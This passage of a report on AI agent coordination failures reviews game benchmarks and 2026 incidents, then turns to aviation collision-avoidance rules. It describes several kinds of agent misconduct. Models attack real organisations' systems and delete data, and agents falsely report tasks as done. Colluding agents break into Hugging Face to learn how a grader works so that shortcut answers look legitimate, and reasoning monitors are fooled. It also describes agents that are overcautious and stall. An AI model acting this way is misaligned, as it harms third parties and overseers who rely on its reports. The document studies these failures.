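| Cat and Dog | Signal which animal is there, or pay to show it | 9.75 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ad-hoc conventions | Play a similar signalling game for ten rounds | 96.3 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
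| Ad-hoc conventions, permuted | The same, but Alice can't see which signal her button sends | 73.4 | 51.2 | 43.7 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card when one code is best | 9.48 | 6.48 | 6.55 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | Signal a card when two codes are equally good | 9.87 | 9.53 | 7.10 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | −184.6 | −146.9 | −93.4 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other where only one fits | −11.5 | −21.8 | −16.0 |
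| Matrix game | Choose a matching row and column in a grid | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Permuted levers | Match levers that each player sees in a different order | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

In the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, the instructions lowered the average score from 9.53 out of 10 to 7.10, below the 8 points that the game's safe option offers. Without the instructions, nearly all the programs had paired A with 1 and C with 2. This code is arbitrary in theory, and the instructions discouraged it.

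The instructions had a stronger effect on text agents. They reduced the rate of serious failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Some of that improvement came from excessive caution. In the ad-hoc conventions game, agents can try a signal in the first round, see whether the guess was right, and use what they learned in later rounds. A lucky first guess leads to 100 points and an unlucky one to 80, so this approach averages 90. Without the instructions, the two models scored 96 and 83. With them, both chose the sure 5 points in every round and finished with 50. The researchers had set the failure threshold at 49.5, so none of these games counted as failures.

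In Brittle Bridge, that caution made failures more frequent but less severe. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14 per cent of games without the instructions and 30 per cent with them, but its average score improved from −150 to −16. A collapse loses 1,000 points, so these averages imply that the bridge collapsed in about one game in seven without the instructions and never with them. The new failures were stand-offs in which each agent waited for the other to step on first. Two driverless Waymo cars have similarly got stuck at a narrow passage, each trying to give way to the other. Tie-breaking rules for collision avoidance exist to prevent such stand-offs.

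The researchers also had a language model write and revise definitions, keeping those that improved cross-play. The winning definition was about a third as long as the handwritten one and instructed agents to prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several interpretations by a partner. It worked better than the handwritten one for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent and brought modest gains when different models played together. Neither definition helped in a small form of Hanabi.

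Hayler and colleagues prefer too little coordination to a confident mismatch. This is reasonable if coordinating too little is safe. But in the earlier dialysis clinic example, a purchasing agent that declined to rely on any ambiguous term might never order the fluid, and patients would miss treatment anyway.

### When agents can talk

Players in Cat and Dog cannot talk to each other, whereas most real agents can ask a question. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) let pairs of language models talk in any format they chose. Each agent received a copy of the same small maze with about half the squares hidden, and both had to agree on every move. The score measured progress towards the goal, from 0 for getting no closer to 1 for reaching it.

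The researchers tested 32 models on a maze. Nearly all did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, even though many could solve the maze well from two half-maps. The copies had the same training, so a difference between developers can't explain the drop. Sharing information and agreeing on moves was a separate difficulty from solving the maze.

In one exchange, two copies of Grok-3 used maze coordinates such as (1,2), but one put the row first and the other the column, and neither said which order it was using. The maze started at (1,1) and ended at (5,5), which refer to the same squares in either order, so the agents could agree on both points without noticing the mismatch. The clinic and wholesaler's two readings of "deadline" similarly went unnoticed because early shipments satisfied both.

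The scores of mixed pairs depended heavily on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 typically opened by setting out a coordinate system, the starting square and the information it needed, but when it went second, it partly copied its partner's looser style. Having o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model replaced it helped more than bringing o3 in later to fix a confused conversation.

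These are 2025 models, and newer ones may explain their terms more often. The result still supports settling definitions at the start. A protocol could require both agents to do this, so that it wouldn't depend on which company's agent wrote first.

### Do mixed teams do worse?

The best evidence that language models can work with unfamiliar partners comes from the cooperative card game Hanabi. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five. For cross-play, it combined Grok-3-mini, whose own teams averaged 14.9 points, with o4-mini, whose own teams averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini player and one to four o4-mini players scored between those two averages.

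This is very different from the drop to 2.52 among the agents Hu and colleagues trained. A single Grok-3-mini player in a team of five raised the score by about 1.7 points, while a fifth of the average gap between the two models would be 0.7, so there is no sign that mixing models lowered the score.

Ramesh and colleagues describe the result as preliminary, and it rests on one pair of models. All the players also used the same prompts and note-keeping method, which agents from separate companies might not. The models may also have learned some of the same conventions from the many published discussions of Hanabi strategy. Companies have no comparable public guide to what "authorised" means in each other's software.

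In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) found a drawback in a more demanding game, where teams of three agents explore, gather materials, build and fight over a long period. Some tasks require agents to act at the same moment, and others require one agent to finish what another has started. The benchmark scores these joint tasks separately from tasks that one agent can do alone.

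The researchers compared the scores of six mixed teams with the average scores of the same models in teams of copies. All six mixed teams did worse on joint tasks, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. That drop is substantial because even the best team of copies earned only 17.5 per cent of the available points for joint tasks at that difficulty. Five of the six did better on individual tasks, and overall scores changed little. Roles also affected joint scores. One team earned 5.0 per cent on joint tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the warrior and 8.6 per cent after all three models switched roles. Both scores were below the 11.9 per cent average for teams of copies.

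The two studies may therefore conflict less than they seem. In both, mixed teams' total scores were broadly in line with those of the models involved. Tessera and colleagues found a drop in coordination only when they scored it separately, and Hanabi's single total would not show such a drop separately. The maze results fall somewhere in between. Mixed pairs rarely beat the stronger model paired with its own copy, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini did worse together than either did with a copy of itself.

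When Tessera and colleagues stopped agents from sending messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on joint tasks fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent. Each team consisted of copies of the same model, so the test doesn't measure how much messaging would help agents that use words differently.

### Finding out what a partner can do

An agent can also use its first few moves to learn about its partner. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trained small game-playing agents, not language models. Some of their training partners followed one fixed convention, while others could adapt to several conventions but not all. The trained agent learned to try a high-reward convention first and to adopt its partner's convention if the partner did not follow.

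When some conventions had higher payoffs than others, these agents scored 10 to 50 per cent more than earlier methods when paired with adaptable partners, and up to 5 per cent less when paired with inflexible ones. They scored less because they used three to six moves for probing, while most other agents adopted their partner's convention within three.

ConventionPlay helped most when both agents were inclined to follow. In a simulated manufacturing task, one earlier method scored 88 out of 100 with inflexible partners but only 9 with adaptable ones, because each agent kept making non-committal moves while it waited for the other to choose. The better version of ConventionPlay scored 83 with both kinds of partner. An agent that adapts well to others can therefore fail badly when its partner is also adaptable.

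The tests did not pair ConventionPlay agents with each other, so it is unclear what happens if both try to lead. Probing is also suitable only when mistakes do little harm. A purchasing agent could ask for a quotation to see how a seller responds, but it shouldn't place an irreversible order to find out what "authorised" means.

### From game scores to physical or financial harm

A low score does not measure harm and sometimes reflects a sensible choice. In Cat and Dog, a pair that always removes the wall earns half the maximum but never guesses wrong. Averages can also hide the outcomes that matter most for safety. In Tiny Hanabi, a pair that scores 8 points in every game has the same average as one that scores 10 in 80 per cent of games and zero in the rest.

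The size of the possible loss changes which behaviour is safe. If success pays *G*, failure costs *L* and the sure option pays *S*, a gamble is worthwhile only when

*p* > (*S* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

With a loss of 10, as in Cat and Dog, this gives 0.75. With a loss of 1,000 and the other payoffs unchanged, the agent would need to be more than 99.5 per cent sure of its partner. Models that gamble on an arbitrary code when their odds are roughly even are far from meeting that standard. They might be more careful when much more is at stake, but the collapses in Brittle Bridge give reason to doubt it, because the rules stated the 1,000-point penalty.

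The games say little about how often real agents will cause damage. Suppose that one order in 1,000 depends on a term the companies never defined, that the agents interpret it differently half the time, and that one in ten of those mistakes is irreversible. Then one order in 20,000 would end in an irreversible mistake:

1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20,000

Game results are only loosely relevant to the middle figure and irrelevant to the others. Those depend on what the companies buy, what they have agreed, and whether a person or a spending limit stops the order in time. For a robot or a vehicle, they would also depend on physical safeguards such as an emergency brake.

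High scores would not establish safety either. Hayler and colleagues regard success in their games as necessary but not sufficient for reliable real-world coordination. Both players in these games read the same rules, so they at least agree on what a cat is and on the penalty for a wrong guess. The clinic and the wholesaler each work from private instructions, so their agents could coordinate perfectly in all nine games and still disagree about a deadline.

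## What has gone wrong when AI agents met other agents and real systems?

In the coordination games, agents that make mistakes lose only points. In 2026, researchers and AI companies also reported what agents did when they could reach real mailboxes, private data and strangers' computers. In most cases one organisation had set up all the agents, so the reports are only partial evidence about independently built agents.

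### Six agents on two chat servers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and long-term memory, with almost no limits on what they could run. All six used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and messaging. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, while the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

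One agent read its own earlier messages and mistook them for another agent's. The mistake was plausible because all the agents on a server had the same model and software, so a near-copy could well have been writing there. Only one agent had to make an error, but that error would be very unlikely in a channel that no other agent used. If the dialysis clinic's purchasing agent misidentified a sender in the same way, it might read its own proposed delivery date as the wholesaler's acceptance.

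In another case, two agents agreed with each other, but both relied on the same compromised identity. Agreement is useful when the checks behind it are independent. If one identity check in ten goes wrong, two independent checks would both go wrong one time in 100, but two agents that rely on the same account would go wrong together one time in ten. A single agent that trusted the account would have been just as mistaken, and the second agent's agreement added false reassurance but no evidence. Better standards for agent identity would make such an account harder to compromise, but both checks would still depend on the same account.

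Agents can also make the same errors without sharing a source. Reid and colleagues cite tests of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

In several other cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent, which had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its whole email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. A false report is a fault in one agent, but it becomes dangerous to others once a partner acts on it. The partner would be like the Gettysburg's crew, who did not know that their identification equipment had failed.

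The study does not show how often these failures happen, because the researchers were looking for them and needed only one example to establish each. The agents were also less independent than their set-up suggests, since people initiated most of their actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run.

### More than 100 agents on one platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a larger scale. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, shared an internal platform where they could post in a forum, send private messages, arrange meetings and trade. They ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class versions, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They had weeks of shared history by the time of the tests. The platform limited how often they could post and restricted agents with poor reputations.

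Each of the four tests began with a deliberate attack rather than an accidental interface failure. But the intermediary agents had no hostile purpose, and the attacks worked because of what those agents assumed about each other.

In the first test, the attacker sent one message to one agent. The message spread to all six agents in the test, and each disclosed its principal's private data and passed the message on. This continued for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, at the victims' expense, until the agents reached their action limits. Each agent had treated a fellow agent's request as legitimate. If each had independently had a 60 per cent chance of complying, the chance of all six complying would have been below 5 per cent. Agents therefore probably complied often, unless the researchers made many attempts and reported the most striking one.

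In the second test, an attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another. The accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents invented supporting details. One called the discussion "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. The agents treated each comment as if it were a separate observation. This failure did require many agents, since no single agent could have produced the apparent consensus.

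In the third, one attacker used three accounts that posed as independent and vouched for each other. Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds, then named five agents it had actually exchanged private messages with and summarized each conversation. A few refused, including one that wrote "a chorus is not a credential". The agents that complied had tried to verify the request, but their check led back to the attacker, much as the two agreeing agents in the smaller study had relied on one identity.

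The fourth test comes closest to an interface failure, because the messages between the agents didn't record where the request had come from. The attacker gave one agent a friendly-sounding reason to collect information about another agent's principal. The first agent assumed that it was helping and rewrote the request in its own words. The second agent saw only an ordinary message from a colleague and assumed that the request had started there. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed a medical schedule, a disability accommodation and an emergency contact.

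Microsoft Research concludes that testing agents in isolation cannot reproduce any of these patterns. This is convincing for how the accusation grew and how the request's origin was lost, but less so for the disclosures, because a tester could send the same text to one agent and see whether it gives away private data.

Stronger models may also resist attacks better. In earlier tests on a simulated marketplace, Microsoft Research found that GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to planted instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. The account of the network tests does not separate the results by model, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the network and how much from the weaker models in it.

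Some agents became more cautious without being told to. One wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. A few such agents can greatly limit the spread of a message that each agent passes to only one other. If one agent in five refuses to pass it on, the message has only about an 11 per cent chance of getting past ten agents (0.8¹⁰). But the caution spread the same way the false accusation had, through agents repeating what their peers wrote, so it is not clear that a network would reliably settle on the safer norm.

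### Tests that reached the real internet

AI companies measure a model's hacking ability with exercises called capture the flag, in which the model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. The model's only information about its surroundings comes from its instructions and the computers' responses. It has to use this to determine whether each system is part of the exercise or somebody's property.

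On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. In every case the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack.

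TechSpot mentions a misunderstanding involving Anthropic. If the other party was Irregular, the two organisations understood the network differently before any model started work, and the models were given the mistaken understanding as fact.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. As with track number 4474 on the Vincennes, one label referred to two things. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

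An internal research model tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model later realised its mistake and stopped its attack at once. Stopping may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most replays.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then got into one security company's live database. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that examine new software in isolation. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that case as closely, but the incident suggests that the interface also lacked a working way for the model to stop.

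These failures required both an open internet connection and a model that used it to attack. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but a more careful model could also have stopped.

### How far were the models at fault?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, mainly because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it concluded it had relied too much on the models' own accounts. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and partly to recklessness, in which it continues a task despite possible harm.

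The main evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers took each tool result the model had received during the incident and showed it separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly done so for about 1 per cent. Part of this gap may exist because the copies were asked directly and the original was busy with its task. For 27 per cent of its actions, the original did not address the issue in its reasoning. But for 72 per cent, it described the results as part of the simulation.

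A more innocent explanation is that the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and it interpreted the evidence to fit. People do this too. The F-15 pilots over Iraq expected no friendly helicopters and identified two Black Hawks as Iraqi.

Anthropic's replays suggest that the model's false belief about the internet does not fully explain its behaviour. Researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replies acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still took out-of-bounds actions about 45 per cent of the time, much as before. Belief did have some effect. When an added line explicitly stated that the system was live and on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays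 it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The researchers also tested the missing rule about scope. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Share of replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

So leaving out the rule was a serious omission, but stating it once might not have been enough in runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours. The test does not settle this, because the reminders came when the model was already on a harmful course, and a rule in the original instructions might have prevented that.

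Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

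Anthropic is judging its own models here, using methods it calls imperfect, and has given the research organisation METR access for an independent investigation. But its conclusion is more credible because it is less favourable to the company than its first one. The incidents were mistakes of identification that began with false information from the environment, and the models made them worse by how they handled the evidence.

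The first three incidents spanned six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. This rate does not measure how likely a model with an open connection is to attack a real system, because the review covered runs in which a model might have had internet access, and many may have had none. The first search also missed the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

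### When access was deliberate, or agents worked together

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates this case from the others because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how the model targeted a real software project whose name resembled that of its simulated target. The model kept pressing the project's maintainer to accept harmful code after the harm had been pointed out. It acted as if it had authority over an unrelated project. It had not been told anything false about the network, so this was mainly the agent's fault, even if the limits of the task were unclear.

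The incident that OpenAI disclosed in July did require many agents. Its models were taking security tests in separate sessions and were supposed to work alone, but from May they left messages for each other in a shared service for installing software. According to Lu and Bengio, this grew into a network of about 1,200 agents that shared over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

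The agents had found a shortcut to the right answers. They assumed that the grader, the program that marked the tests, would inspect their activity records and reject answers obtained that way, but it compared only the final answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could make their results look legitimate. A sentence explaining the grading would have removed the reason for the break-in, but it would also have told the agents that the grader would not detect cheating.

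OpenAI also wrongly assumed that separate sessions meant separate agents. Staff noticed some of the agents' communication in May but did not recognise the wider risk, and the broader investigation did not begin until 19 July. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "Peers doing it. We should continue." The agents coordinated well with each other, so the case is closer to collusion than to semantic divergence.

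### A place in a gym class

Lu and Bengio, citing ABC News, describe a case from ordinary use. An Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the front of the queue, which moved its user to third. He had not asked for this and told the agent to reverse it, but the agent could not restore the other person's place.

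The agent took the system's acceptance of a request as permission to make it. The gym's software accepted cancellations without checking whose booking was being cancelled, and the agent could use operations that the normal booking screen did not offer. Few customers would have found this weakness, but it became a problem when an agent acted for one of them. The harm required both an ordinary software fault, the missing check, and the agent's poor judgement in removing a stranger. It was irreversible, like the clinic's purchase of a water-treatment unit, but much less serious.

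Reid and colleagues warn that a business may not realise that an agent is acting for its customer. It might then treat its service as fully under its control, even though part of the interaction depends on software that somebody else governs.

### Where the one-in-three figure comes from

About one in three failures in multi-agent systems comes from miscoordination, according to a frequently cited figure from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The study covered seven popular frameworks and more than 200 tasks, and used six expert annotators. A framework is software for building a team of agents, such as a planner, a programmer and a tester, and the same designer normally writes all the roles. *ToMAS* (2026), which draws on the same work to test how well agents model each other, gives the total as 1,642 annotated runs. It defines miscoordination as failures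 to track, interpret or respond correctly to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions.

The figure is a share of failures, so it does not show how often teams fail. A third of failures would amount to one task in ten for a team that fails at 30 per cent of its tasks, but one in 100 for a team that fails at 3 per cent. The category also covers more than misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues include failing to ask for clarification and withholding information, but also drifting away from the task and acting against one's own stated reasoning, both of which an agent can do by itself.

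Whether the share would be higher for agents from separate companies is uncertain. They have less in common, which should make misunderstandings more likely. But Reid and colleagues found that businesses usually connect agents by a simple handover that passes on the whole context, often with only one agent active at a time, which leaves little to misread. The figure does show that agents can fail to coordinate even when they have the same designer. *ToMAS* adds that clear roles and procedures reduce design failures, but misalignment between the agents persists.

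Newer research has not filled the gap. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies what went wrong in discussions between agents, but it covers only multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how many similar misunderstandings did no harm. Its categories still need testing on agents in real use.

### Few documented cases between companies

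The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the evidence of failures between agents in deployed systems as limited. It was published in February, before most of these incidents, but there are still few documented failures between agents that different companies built and operate. The gym booking comes close, but the agent was dealing with ordinary software rather than another agent. The Microsoft agents represented different people, but they all worked on one company's platform.

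Models from several developers share an environment in the AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. Reid and colleagues report that the agents there came to treat a fabrication as established fact and defended it against correction. The failure required several agents, because each found support for the falsehood in what the others had written. But one organiser ran the experiment, so the agents did not bring with them the private rules and definitions of separate companies.

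The shortage of cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Anthropic found its incidents by searching records it already held, and its first search still missed one. A misunderstanding between two companies' agents would be harder to find, because each company holds only its own agent's records.

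## What does a working safety rule between independently built systems look like?

Since 1990, airline flights have used the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) to determine which of two aircraft on a collision course climbs and which descends. The computers on the two aircraft must coordinate this within seconds, though they may come from competing manufacturers and the crews may never have spoken to each other. International rules call such equipment an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS).

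The FAA, the US aviation regulator, traces work on collision avoidance systems to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. The earliest designs, which did not need other aircraft to cooperate, proved impractical, partly because two aircraft's escape manoeuvres can cancel each other out without a reliable link between them. Later designs worked in staged tests but protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment, and they would have raised too many false alarms near busy airports. TCAS instead uses the transponders that most aircraft already carried for air traffic control.

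### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio. It works out each aircraft's distance from the delay of the reply, and the reply usually includes the altitude. TCAS then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate how much time is left. For two aircraft 9.9 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots, that is

9.9 ÷ 710 × 3,600 ≈ 50 seconds

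At cruising altitude, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) first warns the crew about 48 seconds before a possible collision, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. A voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the crew looks for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb". The first alarm sounded at roughly the same point before the 2002 collision at Überlingen, Germany.

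To choose between climbing and descending, the computer projects the other aircraft's path and simulates its own aircraft doing each. It assumes that the pilot will react within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. It then picks the direction that leaves more vertical space, unless that would mean crossing the other aircraft's altitude and the other direction leaves enough space.

Before choosing whether to climb or descend, the computer checks for a message from the other aircraft. If one aircraft has chosen to climb, its message rules out climbing for the other, which must then descend. One aircraft usually detects the danger slightly earlier, so the second receives the message before choosing and takes the opposite direction.

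If both aircraft detect the danger at the same moment, neither has received the other's message yet, and both may choose to climb. The aircraft with the higher transponder address, an identification number unique to each aircraft, then reverses its choice. The Boeing at Überlingen had the address 894012 and the Tupolev 154F38, in a notation that uses letters as extra digits, so the Boeing would have had to reverse in that case.

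Without such a number, two identical computers in mirror-image positions could both switch to "descend", then both switch back. Every manufacturer builds in the same convention, but the language models in the Cat and Dog game had no such convention.

### How little the aircraft need to share

The two computers need each other's altitude and address, a message that rules out one direction, and the same rule for breaking ties. They do not exchange routes, and neither needs information about the other's manufacturer or how it tracks traffic. Each calculates how steeply its own aircraft should climb or descend. The aircraft that gives way in a tie can run an older version of the software.

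The message is also harder to misread than "authorised", because an altimeter settles what "up" means.

An airline benefits from TCAS even if other airlines have not bought it. If the other aircraft has only an ordinary transponder that reports altitude, TCAS chooses a manoeuvre on its own. It offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and a wrong altitude report can make its advice wrong.

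FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few. The estimate depends on pilots responding the way the software was designed for. The coordination message sent to the other aircraft records what one computer has advised, but it doesn't guarantee that the crew will follow the advice.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard collided at night with a Boeing cargo aircraft carrying two pilots near Überlingen, killing everyone on both aircraft. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich. They carried the same model of TCAS, and the BFU found no sign that either unit had malfunctioned.

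One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the on-screen collision alert and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich eleven times. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus and noticed the conflict late.

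| Seconds before collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend | Instructor tells the pilot to descend | |
| 36 | Finishes the instruction | Pilot starts down; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction | Crew acknowledges it and keeps descending | |
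| 22 | | | TCAS advises a faster descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 13 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | | Crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 8 | | TCAS advises a faster climb; the descent continues | |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on that flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend and told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

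The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The TCAS advisories should also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

### Which instruction had priority?

The documents in force were unclear on this. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. Its table of responses listed the climb as a recommendation, but another page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory.

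The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but it also told pilots to follow advisories without delay. Flight procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority". ICAO's warning against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The plainest statement, that pilots should follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it, was in training objectives ICAO circulated in 1997.

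The BFU listed the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes, and the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations as a systemic cause. The Tupolev's manual banned such a descent, so it is hard to argue that the crew had no guidance. But the same manual gave the controller priority, and obeying the ban would have meant ignoring the controller.

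The BFU believed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Training also mattered, because the pilots had studied TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator, and neither had experienced a real advisory. Russia did not require the system on domestic flights.

That version of TCAS could in principle have saved them, because it could reverse both advisories if a crew did the opposite of its advisory. But it could do so only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers had set such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust. The two aircraft descended at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS never reversed its advisories.

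A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier. According to FlightGlobal, a Boeing 747 pilot was descending with a controller's clearance and ignored a TCAS advisory to climb, while the pilot of a DC-10 followed an advisory to descend. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and swerved violently, passing within 10 metres. The Japanese investigators' report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

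### New rules and new software

In August 2002, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* urged governments to ensure that pilots followed advisories even against a controller's instruction. The attached training material explains that a crew that ignores TCAS can be more dangerous than one without it, because the ignored unit still restricts the other aircraft's choices. The Tupolev's computer had selected a climb, which ruled out a climb for the Boeing, even though the Tupolev was descending.

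ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes the amendments that followed, which the Flight Safety Foundation (2004) dates to November 2003. Pilots now had to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, and were never to manoeuvre the opposite way. The ICAO text makes an exception if compliance would endanger the aircraft, and it gives warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground priority over TCAS.

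Controllers were already supposed to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after the advisory, and the controller missed the report. The BFU therefore recommended developing a way to send advisories to controllers automatically.

The software took longer to change. In June 2008, US standards-setters approved version 7.1, which can reverse its advice when two aircraft climb or descend together at nearly the same altitude. It also replaced the ambiguous phrase "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Version 7.0 had used the old phrase to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly, but some increased their vertical speed instead. The new instruction is sometimes stronger than the situation requires, but the designers accepted that to make the meaning clear.

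### A different design that still works with TCAS

TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers used computers to work out in advance which advisory would give the best expected result in each situation, weighing the risk of collision against the disruption of needless alarms. The two systems can therefore alert a crew at different times or direct it to fly a different way.

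The FAA's *Collision Avoidance Systems* describes ACAS Xa, the version for current TCAS users, as designed to work with TCAS II. Older units can't interpret new messages, so ACAS Xa has to rule out a direction using messages that TCAS II already recognises, and follow the same kind of restriction when it receives one. It can still use its own method to choose a direction within that restriction.

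GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, notes that manufacturers must meet the interoperability provisions "without exception or deviation". The standard includes the algorithms as computer code, some required and others only suggested. It sets out bench tests for the collision-avoidance logic, and tests of installed equipment where bench tests are not enough. The standards body RTCA (2021) recorded that its European counterpart had approved a separate interoperability standard for collision avoidance systems.

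According to ICAO, simulations indicated that ACAS Xa would reduce the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20 per cent compared with the latest TCAS II, with fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. ICAO accepted ACAS Xa as a fully interoperable alternative to TCAS II. The simulations are good evidence about the logic, but the researchers decide how the simulated pilots respond. The Überlingen collision would have been hard to predict from a model in which crews always comply.

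### Delivery drones near Dallas

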